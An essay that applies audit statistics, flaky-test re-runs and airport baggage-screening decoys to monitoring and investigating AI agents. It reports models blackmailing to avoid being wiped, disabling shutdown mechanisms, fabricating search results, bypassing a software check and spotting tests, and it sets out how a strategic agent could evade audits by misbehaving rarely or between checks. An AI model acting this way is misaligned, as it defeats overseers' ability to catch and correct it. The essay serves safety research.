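Real auditors usually know more about a case than the type of claim. The Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a statistical model to score each Supplemental Security Income (SSI) case for the likelihood of an overpayment, and reviews the cases with the highest scores. This is a sensible use of staff, but the agency learns little about the cases it doesn't review. It is supposed to review even low-risk cases every six years. The SSA Office of the Inspector General looked at one of 20 segments of the caseload and identified 53,744 people who had gone more than ten years without a review. It checked a random sample of 275 of them and found overpayments due to unreported income and assets. The overpayments may have totaled $380 million, according to Disability Scoop's *SSI May Have Overpaid $380 Million To Beneficiaries*.

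According to its *2009 SSI Statement* (2009), the agency measures its overall accuracy by reviewing a random selection of cases every month, rather than relying on the high-scoring ones. The US tax authority, the IRS, also runs two kinds of audit, one of suspicious returns and one of a random sample.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could both find as much unpaid tax as possible and estimate the average underpayment across all returns. It used tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random and examined almost line by line, so the researchers already knew what an audit of each one would find. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 to audit, then estimated the average underpayment for the whole group. The researchers ran every method on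 20 different subsets of the data.

| Method of choosing returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the error between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Weighted lottery, version that found most tax | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
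| Weighted lottery, steadier version | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5 points | 38.3% |

Auditing the most suspicious returns found more than three times as much money as auditing returns at random, but gave a consistently wrong estimate. The researchers' own method, the weighted lottery, sorts returns into groups by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups, but gives every return some chance of selection. The estimate corrects for the uneven odds. For example, a return with a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times, to stand in for similar returns that nobody audited.

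The lottery found almost as much tax as the targeted method, and its estimates were almost exactly right on average. But a single estimate from the lottery version that found the most tax could easily be 30 percent too high or too low, because a few heavily weighted returns can change it a lot. A cheaper compromise was to choose 10 percent of the audits at random and target the rest. When all the results were used to train the model that made the estimate, this cut the average error from 16.4 to 6.1 percent.

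Sabotage may also be much rarer than tax evasion, and random samples often miss rare things. If two of the housing company's thousand flats are dangerous, a random sample of thirty will miss both 94 percent of the time. A clean sample would therefore be almost no evidence that every flat is safe, though it would be fairly good evidence that the electrician is not ruining half of them.

An auditor checking a random sample may also open a case that contains a problem and see nothing wrong. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS used random audits to estimate that underreporting of individual income tax came to $145 billion a year in 2014 to 2016. After adjusting for what its examiners had probably missed, the IRS raised the estimate to $278 billion.

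To make the adjustment, the IRS compares examiners with one another and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. The estimate will be too low if all the examiners miss the same kind of evasion, and too high if some of them see evasion where there is none. IRS officials told GAO that they could not easily check the estimate in the field, because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. The method also needs a lot of audits, preferably at least 15 returns with the same kind of income for each examiner. But random audits are easy to cut because so many of them find nothing. The random sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 a year, which the IRS attributed to a lack of resources.

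AI developers have an advantage here because they can give the same code to several reviewers who don't know each other's verdicts, and they can plant faults and count how many the reviewers find.

### Catching an agent and deterring it

An audit can detect a bad act that has already happened, or deter one by making it not worth the risk. The same audit rate may work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

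If reviewers check a random 1 percent of an agent's actions and always recognise a bad one, they will catch a single bad act 1 percent of the time. If the agent commits 100 bad acts and the reviewers select each action independently, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. For 300 bad acts, it is about 95 percent. If the reviewers recognise only half of the bad acts they check, the chance for 100 acts falls to 39 percent. A small audit budget is therefore a reasonable defence against an agent that has to leave hundreds of small flaws in a company's software, but almost useless for detecting an agent that needs to copy itself to an outside computer only once.

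Deterrence could in principle prevent even a single act. But by the formula for false claims, a 1 percent audit rate deters only if the penalty is at least 100 times what the agent would gain. It is also unclear what would count as a penalty, since a program that owns nothing can't pay a fine. The developer can retrain the model, withdraw it from use, or give it less freedom and watch it more closely. Von Stengel assumes that his game ends once the inspector catches a violation, and one reason he gives is that known violators come under tighter surveillance.

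Such threats could work on a model that has lasting aims, understands that retraining would frustrate them, and believes what the developer has announced. They would not deter a model that misbehaves without a long-term aim. They are also weakest in the highest-stakes cases, where a model has escaped and the developer may be unable to carry them out.

Punishing a model also hurts its developer. Blocki and colleagues point out in their second paper that a hospital that dismisses staff has to hire and train replacements. A company that withdrew its best model would lose sales and slow its own research, so a model might doubt that the company would do it.

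A penalty can also be understood without assuming that the model calculates anything. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study a version of their game in which people copy others who seem to be doing better instead of working out the odds. Violations then spread if violators do better than others, and die out otherwise. Training by trial and error is loosely similar, since behaviour that scores well becomes more common. On this reading, the penalty is a low score, and the audit formula predicts which behaviour training will favour. But misconduct that reviewers fail to notice keeps its full reward, so training on audit results may favour the misconduct that is hardest to see.

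Detection is in one respect more useful against AI than against people. A developer that catches one copy of a model learns something about every copy and can retrain or withdraw them all, whereas a benefits agency that catches one liar still has to find the others. A 63 percent chance of catching at least one of a hundred bad acts may therefore be enough to end the whole campaign, even if the threat of an audit did not deter the model.

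### Spending a checking budget to get better code

Product engineers also have limited capacity for checking, and they ration it in a similar way. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that gives extra checks only to the doubtful steps of a coding agent. The agent fixes software through dozens of steps, such as opening a file, changing some code or running a test. Before each step, a small model scores the proposed action. The agent goes ahead unless the score falls below a threshold, in which case it proposes alternatives and the small model scores those too and picks the best. Comparing alternatives is the resource-intensive audit, and the first score determines which steps receive it.

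On 500 real software problems, an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.47 percent without the checker and 77.20 percent with it. The system compared alternatives at only 3.43 percent of steps and raised costs by 9 percent. When the agent instead compared alternatives at every step and judged them itself, it solved 75.27 percent at more than three times the original cost. The checker also raised a second agent's score from 72.60 to 74.27 percent, although it had not been trained on that agent's actions. Results varied by about a point between runs, so the exact gain is uncertain, and the cost figures exclude running the small model.

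Choosing which items to check has capability value on all three parts of the test. Engineers already do it. Its data can improve a model, since Zou and colleagues trained their checker on 30,000 scored actions. A firm would also pay for it without the threat of a hostile AI, because it fixes more bugs. Research that makes a suspicion score more accurate is therefore likely to help products, at least where the signs of sabotage resemble those of ordinary mistakes. In one comparison on 202 problems, a subset of the full set, Zou and colleagues changed only the model that decided when to check. Their system solved 73.27 percent of the problems with the trained model and 71.12 percent with the untrained one, and it checked slightly fewer steps with the trained model.

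An early experiment with the MiniMax agent gives no reason to spread checks evenly across steps, including those that look fine. The agent solved 75.5 percent of problems with no checks, 75.0 percent with a check on every fifth step, and 76.6 percent with checks on only the closing steps of each task, about 4 percent of all steps. Each checking policy was run only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

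Against a strategic agent, the developer needs some chance of checking every kind of step that could do harm, at rates that depend on what the agent could gain there. Otherwise the agent could learn what the scorer trusts and hide its sabotage in steps that look routine. It would act earlier if reviewers examined only the closing steps, and if they examined every fifth step, it could keep count, as the treaty-breaker does in Dresher's game, and act between checks.

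The parts of audit research with little use in products are therefore those that assume an opponent: how to set audit rates that the agent may know, how many audits to keep in reserve in case all the copies misbehave together, and what threat would deter a model. Estimating how much the reviewers miss is less specific to opponents, because a manufacturer with honest workers also wants to know its defect rate. Researchers who want to avoid helping products could study the questions about opponents with an existing suspicion score, even a mediocre one, and leave building better scores to the engineers already working on them.

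## Re-running an agent to see whether a bad action recurs, as with unreliable software tests

When an audit finds that an agent has done something harmful, the developer still has to work out whether it was a one-off or something the agent does repeatedly. Software teams face a milder version of this problem with automated tests, each of which runs a small part of a program and reports a pass or a fail. Some tests are *flaky*, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, so when a test fails, an engineer will often run it again before looking for a bug.

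### What re-running a failed test settles

Flaky tests are common even at companies with plenty of engineers to fix them. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5 percent of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result, and that almost 16 percent of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test started to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84 percent of the time. The average project had around 1,000 tests, which all had to pass before a release, so a team could expect about 15 failures unrelated to its changes. A later post on Google's testing blog counted about 63,000 tests, out of 4.2 million, that had a flaky run in a single week.

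If a failed test passes on the second run, the engineer can rule out a bug that breaks the program every time, but still doesn't know where the fault lies. The test may be badly written, or the machine running it may have had a problem. The program itself may also have a race condition, a bug that appears only when two parts of a program happen to run in an unlucky order, and customers will eventually run into that bug too.

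Google let its engineers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco admitted that this was not a perfect solution. If a real bug makes a test fail half the time, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, so the rule hides the bug seven times out of eight. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) also warns that re-running can mask real bugs, and that a flaky test can fail every re-run by chance. Micco told a reader who asked that Google kept no accurate count of how often its flaky tests hid real bugs (Google, 2016).

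The rule makes sense for a company with too many false alarms, but it would be a poor one for an agent that may have tried to disable its own monitoring, because even a fault that appears in one run out of five could be serious.

### How much recurrence counts as evidence

Suppose a company discovers that its coding agent has deleted the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on investigating such incidents, points out that the right response depends on why the agent did it. If the agent was only trying to make the program faster, the company could require a person to approve destructive commands, but an agent that intended sabotage would look for a way around that requirement.

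The company restores the agent's files and messages to their state just before the deletion and starts the model again ten times. It can then compare two explanations by their *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is under one explanation than under the other. If an action recurs with probability a under the first explanation and b under the second, the ratio for k recurrences in n re-runs is

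(a / b)^k × ((1 − a) / (1 − b))^(n − k).

Suppose an accident would recur in 5 percent of re-runs and a settled disposition to sabotage in 60 percent. Each recurrence is then 12 times as probable under the disposition as under an accident, and each clean run is less than half as probable. If the agent deletes the code again in six of the ten re-runs, that result is 12⁶ × (0.4 / 0.95)⁴, or about 94,000, times as probable under the disposition. The company multiplies the odds it gave to sabotage before the re-runs by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 10,000 become about 9 to 1. If the agent never repeats the deletion, the result is about 5,700 times as probable under an accident.

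A company that watches millions of runs will see some very strange accidents, so one alarming incident may mean little. Re-runs also avoid this problem, because nobody picked them for looking alarming. When the company counts how often the bad action occurs, it should leave out the original incident, since that incident prompted the investigation.

### Innocent explanations that also recur

The figure of 94,000 depends on the assumption that innocent explanations rarely recur, but many do. For example, an agent might misread its instructions as telling it to remove the monitoring code, and it might repeat that misreading in half of its re-runs. The ratio for six recurrences in ten is then (0.6 / 0.5)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.5)⁴, or about 1.2, which is almost no evidence either way.

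| How often the innocent explanation recurs | Likelihood ratio in favour of sabotage | Odds of sabotage, starting from 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94,000 | 9 to 1 |
| 20% | 46 | 1 to 220 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1 to 8,200 |

Even rare misunderstandings weaken the evidence for sabotage if they recur often. Suppose only one innocent incident in a hundred comes from a misunderstanding that recurs half the time, and the rest are accidents that recur 5 percent of the time. Six recurrences in ten re-runs would then favour sabotage by only about 120:1, raising the odds of sabotage from 1:10,000 to about 1:80. The accidents hardly affect this result, because almost none would recur six times.

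More re-runs from the same point would not remove this problem, because they all begin with the same instructions and files. Software tests have a similar problem. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied 810 flaky tests in *Systemic Flakiness* and found that 75 percent belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests in each. The tests in a cluster often had one underlying cause, so a dozen failures might come from a single fault. Ten repetitions of a harmful act could likewise come from one ambiguous sentence in the agent's instructions.

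Recurrence can therefore show that a model tends to act a certain way in a certain situation, but it can't show the motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a model's behaviour looked sinister and researchers later found a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained false and damaging claims about Anthropic. The model had apparently taken the claims for an attempt to manipulate it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts. In another, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

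These cases are a reason not to jump to conclusions, but they don't show that most harmful acts by future models will be innocent. Some of the explanations are also incomplete. In one test, Claude Opus 4.1 threatened blackmail in 86 percent of runs, and in 18 percent after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals. The instruction accounts for most of the behaviour, but the remaining rate is still high.

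### Actions that recur only rarely

A harmful action may also have a lasting cause but recur too rarely to appear in ten re-runs. If an action has probability p of recurring in each re-run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent re-runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The company therefore needs 299 re-runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing an action that recurs 1 percent of the time, but only four for one that recurs 60 percent of the time.

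*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) applies the same formula to software. A thousand re-runs have a 63.2 percent chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs on average, but less than a 10 percent chance of revealing one that occurs once in ten thousand. The study suggests using a few re-runs for routine changes, more each night, and the most before a release or for tests that have caused trouble before. An AI company could similarly reserve hundreds of re-runs for the incidents that would be worst if they were deliberate.

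Hundreds of re-runs are affordable for short tasks. In *SWE-Replay*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro on real software problems, and ten attempts at one problem cost $2.88 on average. At that price, 299 attempts would cost about $86. An agent that works for days could cost thousands of times more. Even cheap re-runs can add up to a large expense. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* cites a report that Google spends between 2 and 16 percent of its resources on re-running flaky tests.

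A hostile agent could also avoid detection by misbehaving rarely. If it sabotaged only one suitable task in a hundred, chosen at random, ten re-runs would usually find nothing, and a company using the earlier figures of 5 and 60 percent would wrongly conclude that the incident had been an accident. Ten clean runs provide almost no evidence against behaviour this rare, though they are evidence against frequent behaviour.

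### Where to restart the agent

The recurrence rate also depends on where in the task the company restarts the model, because small random differences early on can lead to quite different work. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on a standard set of software problems. The runs diverged within the first few percent of the agents' text, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). A restart from the beginning may therefore never reach the situation in which the agent did harm, whereas a restart one step before the harmful act may reproduce it nearly every time, because the agent's earlier reasoning has already committed it to that act.

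Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen in *Thought Branches*. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They took 40 written chains of reasoning in which the model had given the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied parts of each into a prompt without the hint. They then ran the model 100 times from the end of each copied part. In general, the more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had gradually influenced the reasoning, and this influence remained after the hint was removed.

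A company that restarts an agent late in its work may thus preserve an influence that it can't see in the transcript. It can learn more by restarting from several points. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a form of binary search for long tasks, in which an investigator restarts the agent halfway through, checks whether the action recurs, and uses the result to decide which half to examine next. If the action is rare from one point and common from a slightly later one, the investigator can closely read the short stretch of work between them.

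All of this assumes that the company can recreate the situation, which requires the full record of messages and a copy of the files from the time. Even then, the agent may have used a live website or another outside service that has since changed. An agent that notices something out of place might also guess that it is in a test and behave better, in which case a re-run without the bad action would be misleading.

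### Re-running a model's thoughts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can restart them from any sentence of it. Macar and colleagues used this to study a fictional blackmail case in which the model plays an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and re-ran the model 100 times for every sentence of its reasoning. A second model sorted the results into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

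In some of its reasoning, the model stated, for example, that its survival mattered more than ethics. To test whether such a sentence caused the blackmail, the researchers replaced it with something different and checked whether the outcome changed. Because models often return to the same idea a few sentences later, the researchers removed it each time it came back and counted how many removals it took until it stopped reappearing. They then looked only at runs in which it never returned.

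To measure the effect, they compared how often each of the six outcomes occurred with and without the idea, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p log(p / q). Here p and q are an outcome's probabilities without and with the idea, and the sum runs over the six outcomes. D is 0 if the idea makes no difference. For self-preservation it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed in half of its runs, a divergence that small would correspond to a change of about two to four percentage points. Statements of self-preservation were also the easiest to get rid of, disappearing after about one to four removals. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan influenced the outcome more.

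This makes the written reasons look more like justifications than causes, but it does not make the blackmail innocent. Something like self-preservation may also have influenced the models without appearing in their text, and Macar and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out. They studied only a few situations. The method currently uses too much computing power for live monitoring, so it is better suited to investigating an incident afterwards.

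They also found that inserting a handwritten expression of doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning barely changed the rate of blackmail. The effects were much larger when they re-ran the model until it produced such a thought itself, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. An investigator who edits a transcript by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that a consideration had no influence on the model.

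### Changing the situation

If a misunderstanding and a hostile motive both lead to the same action, an investigator can look for a change that would affect them differently. Suppose clearer instructions would reduce the action's recurrence rate from 50 to 5 percent if the agent had misunderstood, but leave it at 60 percent if the agent were a saboteur. If the agent still deleted the monitoring code in six of ten re-runs with the clearer instructions, the likelihood ratio in favor of sabotage would be back to about 94,000.

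If an agent repeats the bad action after its instructions are clarified, that is good evidence against a misunderstanding. It is less informative if the agent stops. It may have misunderstood the original instructions, but a hostile model might also stop once the instructions left it no excuse, and wait for a more ambiguous task.

Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS training programme for AI safety, used changes of this kind to study whistleblowing. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. One of the company's files revealed that its main client used the product to watch and target a population. In 65 percent of runs, the model added a warning to the email without being asked. Repeating the test without changing it would have provided little more than that figure.

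Replacing the file with mundane content stopped the whistleblowing completely. Removing only the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35 percent, a much larger drop than any other single change produced. Only removing several possible reasons together brought it close to zero. The recipient also mattered, as the model warned the company's board in 88 percent of runs but its landlords in only 11 percent. Ethical concern was evidently one motive among several. The model behaved almost the same way in runs that included remarks that the situation might be a test as in runs that did not.

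*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* both describe a case closer to misconduct. Researchers asked another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors that the check would block. The model was supposed to fix them all, but it bypassed the check in 13 percent of runs. Its written reasoning often included complaints about the amount of work.

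The researchers tested whether the model was avoiding effort. It took the shortcut less often as they reduced the number of errors, which is what one would expect if it was. When asked what someone else should do in the same position, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it apparently understood the task. The researchers also let it choose how thoroughly a reviewer would check its work. It was no more likely to choose the narrow review, which would have missed the shortcut, after cheating than after doing the job properly.

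They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. The second conclusion is weak, as they acknowledge, because the model might have recognised the review as a test or failed to see how it could use the review. The case shows that a disposition can be robust and unwelcome without amounting to sabotage. OpenAI's November 2026 comparison of matched tasks, described by Mowshowitz, also changed the stated purpose of the work. It found a difference in performance but did not establish a motive.

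### Re-running to get better code

Product engineers already re-run agents to measure progress and for best-of-N selection. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results*, researchers need about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement in a coding agent's success rate, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

Ding and Zhang found a way to make repeated attempts cheaper. Their system, SWE-Replay, lets an agent try a software problem ten times. The first attempt starts from scratch. Before each later one, the system in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to start afresh or to branch off from the middle of an earlier attempt. In the second case, it:

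1. discards earlier attempts whose final code broke the project's existing tests;
2. groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had looked at, and favours the rarer groups;
3. picks a step within the group, favouring those where the agent wrote more paragraphs of reasoning;
4. restores the files to their state before that step and lets the agent continue differently.

At the end, it removes any solution that breaks existing tests and chooses among the rest by majority vote. With Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced the average cost of ten attempts from $2.88 to $2.38, and the agent solved 75.6 percent of 500 problems instead of 75.4 percent. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 58.0 to 60.2 percent and the cost fell by 13 percent. The success rate rose most, from 31 to 38 percent, with a smaller model on 300 problems in several programming languages.

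An investigator needs much of the same equipment: a record of every step, a way to restore the files, and a way to continue from a chosen point. A safety team that made these tools faster or more reliable could easily help product engineers, as could one that improved tools for simulating outside services. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using language models to simulate those services' responses, and SWE-World already used a model to simulate test results for training coding agents.

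But the two groups use the tools differently. Ding and Zhang want one good solution, so they branch where the agent is likely to try something new, and can ignore failed attempts. An investigator wants to know how often the agent does harm from a given point, which requires an unbiased sample that includes both failures and successes. Estimating that an agent sabotages 1 percent of tasks does not by itself improve its work on the rest.

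Re-running as a whole therefore has capability value by all three parts of the test. Engineers already do it, firms would pay for it to find ordinary faults, and its results can help to train a model, because reward models learn by comparing good and bad attempts from the same starting point. Finding the cause of bad behaviour can be even more useful to a product team. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated on a programming test by copying known answers into its solution, but it stopped when it had to note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

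Distinguishing a hostile model from a confused one is the part of this work with the least commercial use. Researchers need to work out how often to expect each to repeat a bad action, which changes would tell them apart, and how to look for an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a good opportunity. A product team can usually stop investigating once a clearer instruction makes the bad behaviour go away, but a safety team still has to find out whether the model misunderstood the first instruction or is waiting for a better chance.

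## Planted temptations and fake attacks, as in airport baggage screening

A developer who suspects that a model is waiting for a good chance to misbehave can test it with a decoy, which is a fake chance to do so. Synthetic attacks test the checker rather than the model.

A decoy is harder to interpret than a planted fault. An electrician who leaves the copper in the housing company's unlocked store may be honest or may have guessed that someone is counting it. But if the engineer passes a flat that the company miswired as a test, the check has failed, whatever the reason.

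### Decoys in computer security

In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, noticed an intruder using them to search for American military secrets. Stoll needed the intruder to stay connected long enough for telephone engineers to trace the call, so he invented a missile defence project and filled an account with documents about it. The intruder stayed connected to read them, and the engineers traced the call to Hanover in West Germany.

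Security teams now use this method routinely. They run servers that no customer uses, or add false passwords to real databases, and wait for someone to access them. Honest users have no reason to access a decoy, so decoys raise few false alarms.

This advantage is smaller with AI agents. A coding agent may look through hundreds of files and open a planted list of passwords just to be thorough. Using one of the passwords would be much more suspicious. A developer could also give the same decoy to an older model that it trusts, to find out how often an agent opens or uses it for innocent reasons.

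Decoys can deter as well as detect. A thief who knows that the company counts some of its copper, but not which reels, has to treat every reel as a risk. A claimant who knows about random audits has the same problem with every claim.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have probably used synthetic attacks for longer than anyone else. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a real bomb, so an airport can't judge them by how many bombs they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which is software that blends a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the weapon and then reveals that it was a test.

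*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the fake weapons must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work. The United States was slower to make full use of the system. In 2003 the TSA, the federal agency in charge of screening, was not using it but planned to activate it, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report by the US audit office, GAO. More than a decade later, GAO still had to recommend that the TSA make its airports submit complete results, and the TSA issued new procedures in October 2016. An AI company that plants attacks could easily fail to collect the results properly too.

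### What 200 planted attacks can show

Suppose an AI developer plants 200 fake attacks in the work that its monitor reviews, and the monitor catches 170. The catch rate c is 170/200, or 85 percent. If the 200 are a random sample of n independent cases, the standard error is

√(c(1 − c)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.025.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the estimate is 85 percent, plus or minus about 5 points. To halve that margin, the developer would need 800 attacks. Even if the monitor had caught all 200 attacks, it might still miss up to about 1.5 percent of such attacks.

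Real sabotage would probably never supply 200 cases, and the developer would not know about the ones its monitor missed. The catch rate, which the IRS does not have for its examiners, also helps estimate how much real misconduct there is. If the checkers find 17 real cases and catch 85 percent of the real cases they see, there were probably about 20.

The margin of 5 points covers only sampling error, not differences between planted attacks and real ones, which may matter much more. Suppose 150 of the planted attacks were crude and the monitor caught 145 of them, while the other 50 were subtle and it caught 25. The overall rate would still be 85 percent, but an attacker who knew the monitor's weakness would use only subtle attacks, and the monitor would catch about half of them. A developer that expects a strategic opponent should look at the lowest catch rate for any type of attack, and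 plant enough attacks of each type to measure it well, since the margin with 50 subtle attacks is about 14 points.

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied the extent of this problem at airports. They took 600 images with fake weapons from one European airport, where screeners caught 88 percent of such weapons on average. They then asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic the images looked, and the screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

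Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. The unrealistic images need not cause a large error, because even if the airport's screeners had caught every weapon in them, they must have caught about 82 percent of the rest. But a bomb hidden by a skilled terrorist might be harder to find than any weapon in the 600 images. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on the fake weapons also tend to do well in certification exams. Similarly, a developer could probably rely on planted attacks to find out which of two monitors is better before it could rely on the exact catch rate.

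The fake weapons looked much more realistic inside bags than among loose items in a tray. Screeners found fault with 8 percent of the bag images and 65 percent of the tray images. Riz à Porta and colleagues still advise against showing fake weapons only in bags, because screeners might stop looking carefully at trays.

### Why people miss rare targets

Airports also plant fake weapons to keep screeners alert, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-rayed bags. They missed about four times as large a share of the tools when 1 percent of the pictures contained one as when half did.

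Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that the volunteers had seen many of the tools they missed. Someone who has pressed the "nothing here" key hundreds of times may press it again out of habit, just before noticing a tool. They had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, in 1,400 pictures each. Ten of the participants could press a key to take back their previous answer, and for them rarity had no statistically significant effect on how often they missed a tool.

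That explanation does not cover harder searches. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that when targets were hard to find, the chance to correct an answer did not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the effect in professional airport officers too.

The best evidence from a real workplace comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the mammograms over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1 percent of the cases the radiologists read. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms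 in a single session that was obviously part of a study. The radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal work, and seven of those 15 were found by all six in the later session.

Rarity can make people miss targets even when they are actively looking for them. In data from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of these each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players usually failed to spot those 30 items.

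| Study | Who searched | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | Volunteers | 7% (in half of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Volunteers | 10% (in half) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | Volunteers | 4% (in half) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists | 12% (in half) | 30% (in about 1%) |
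| Association for Psychological Science | Game players | 8% (items seen over 1% of the time) | 73% (items seen under 0.15%) |

The hospital study can't fully separate the effect of rarity from the effect of knowing about the test. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should try harder for real patients. Either way, a hospital that tested its staff only in the obvious session would have thought they missed 12 percent of these cancers, when they missed 30 percent in daily work.

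Planting more targets helps up to a point, but it can also increase false alarms. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies in 2007, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets and telling people after each answer whether they were right. It also made them raise more false alarms. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which false alarms rose when targets appeared in 98 percent of simulated bags.

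Chen and Howe compared planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. They used artificial images, and instead of a second reader they added enough images with planted targets to raise the share containing a target from 4 to 44 percent. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to say "yes" but no better at telling which images contained a target. Chen and Howe did not recommend a hospital trial.

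Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a better result by scattering 50 planted targets among 250 real searches for the letter T. Students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. However, when students looked for both T and O in a second experiment, planting only Ts helped them find Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that planted targets drew students' gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them search more thoroughly.

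Applying any of this to AI is an inference. People may miss rare targets partly because their minds wander, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). A model that starts afresh with each item hasn't just seen a long run of harmless ones, so it may not have this problem. But the people who review what monitors flag could see real sabotage about as rarely as screeners see bombs. Planted attacks might keep them alert, though Becker and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer who sees only fake data thefts may get no better at noticing falsified test results.

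### Models that can tell a test from real use

The main difficulty with decoys for AI is that models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. A 2025 benchmark found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work, which matters most for control.

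Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. How often models mention unprompted that they might be in a test gives a lower limit. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

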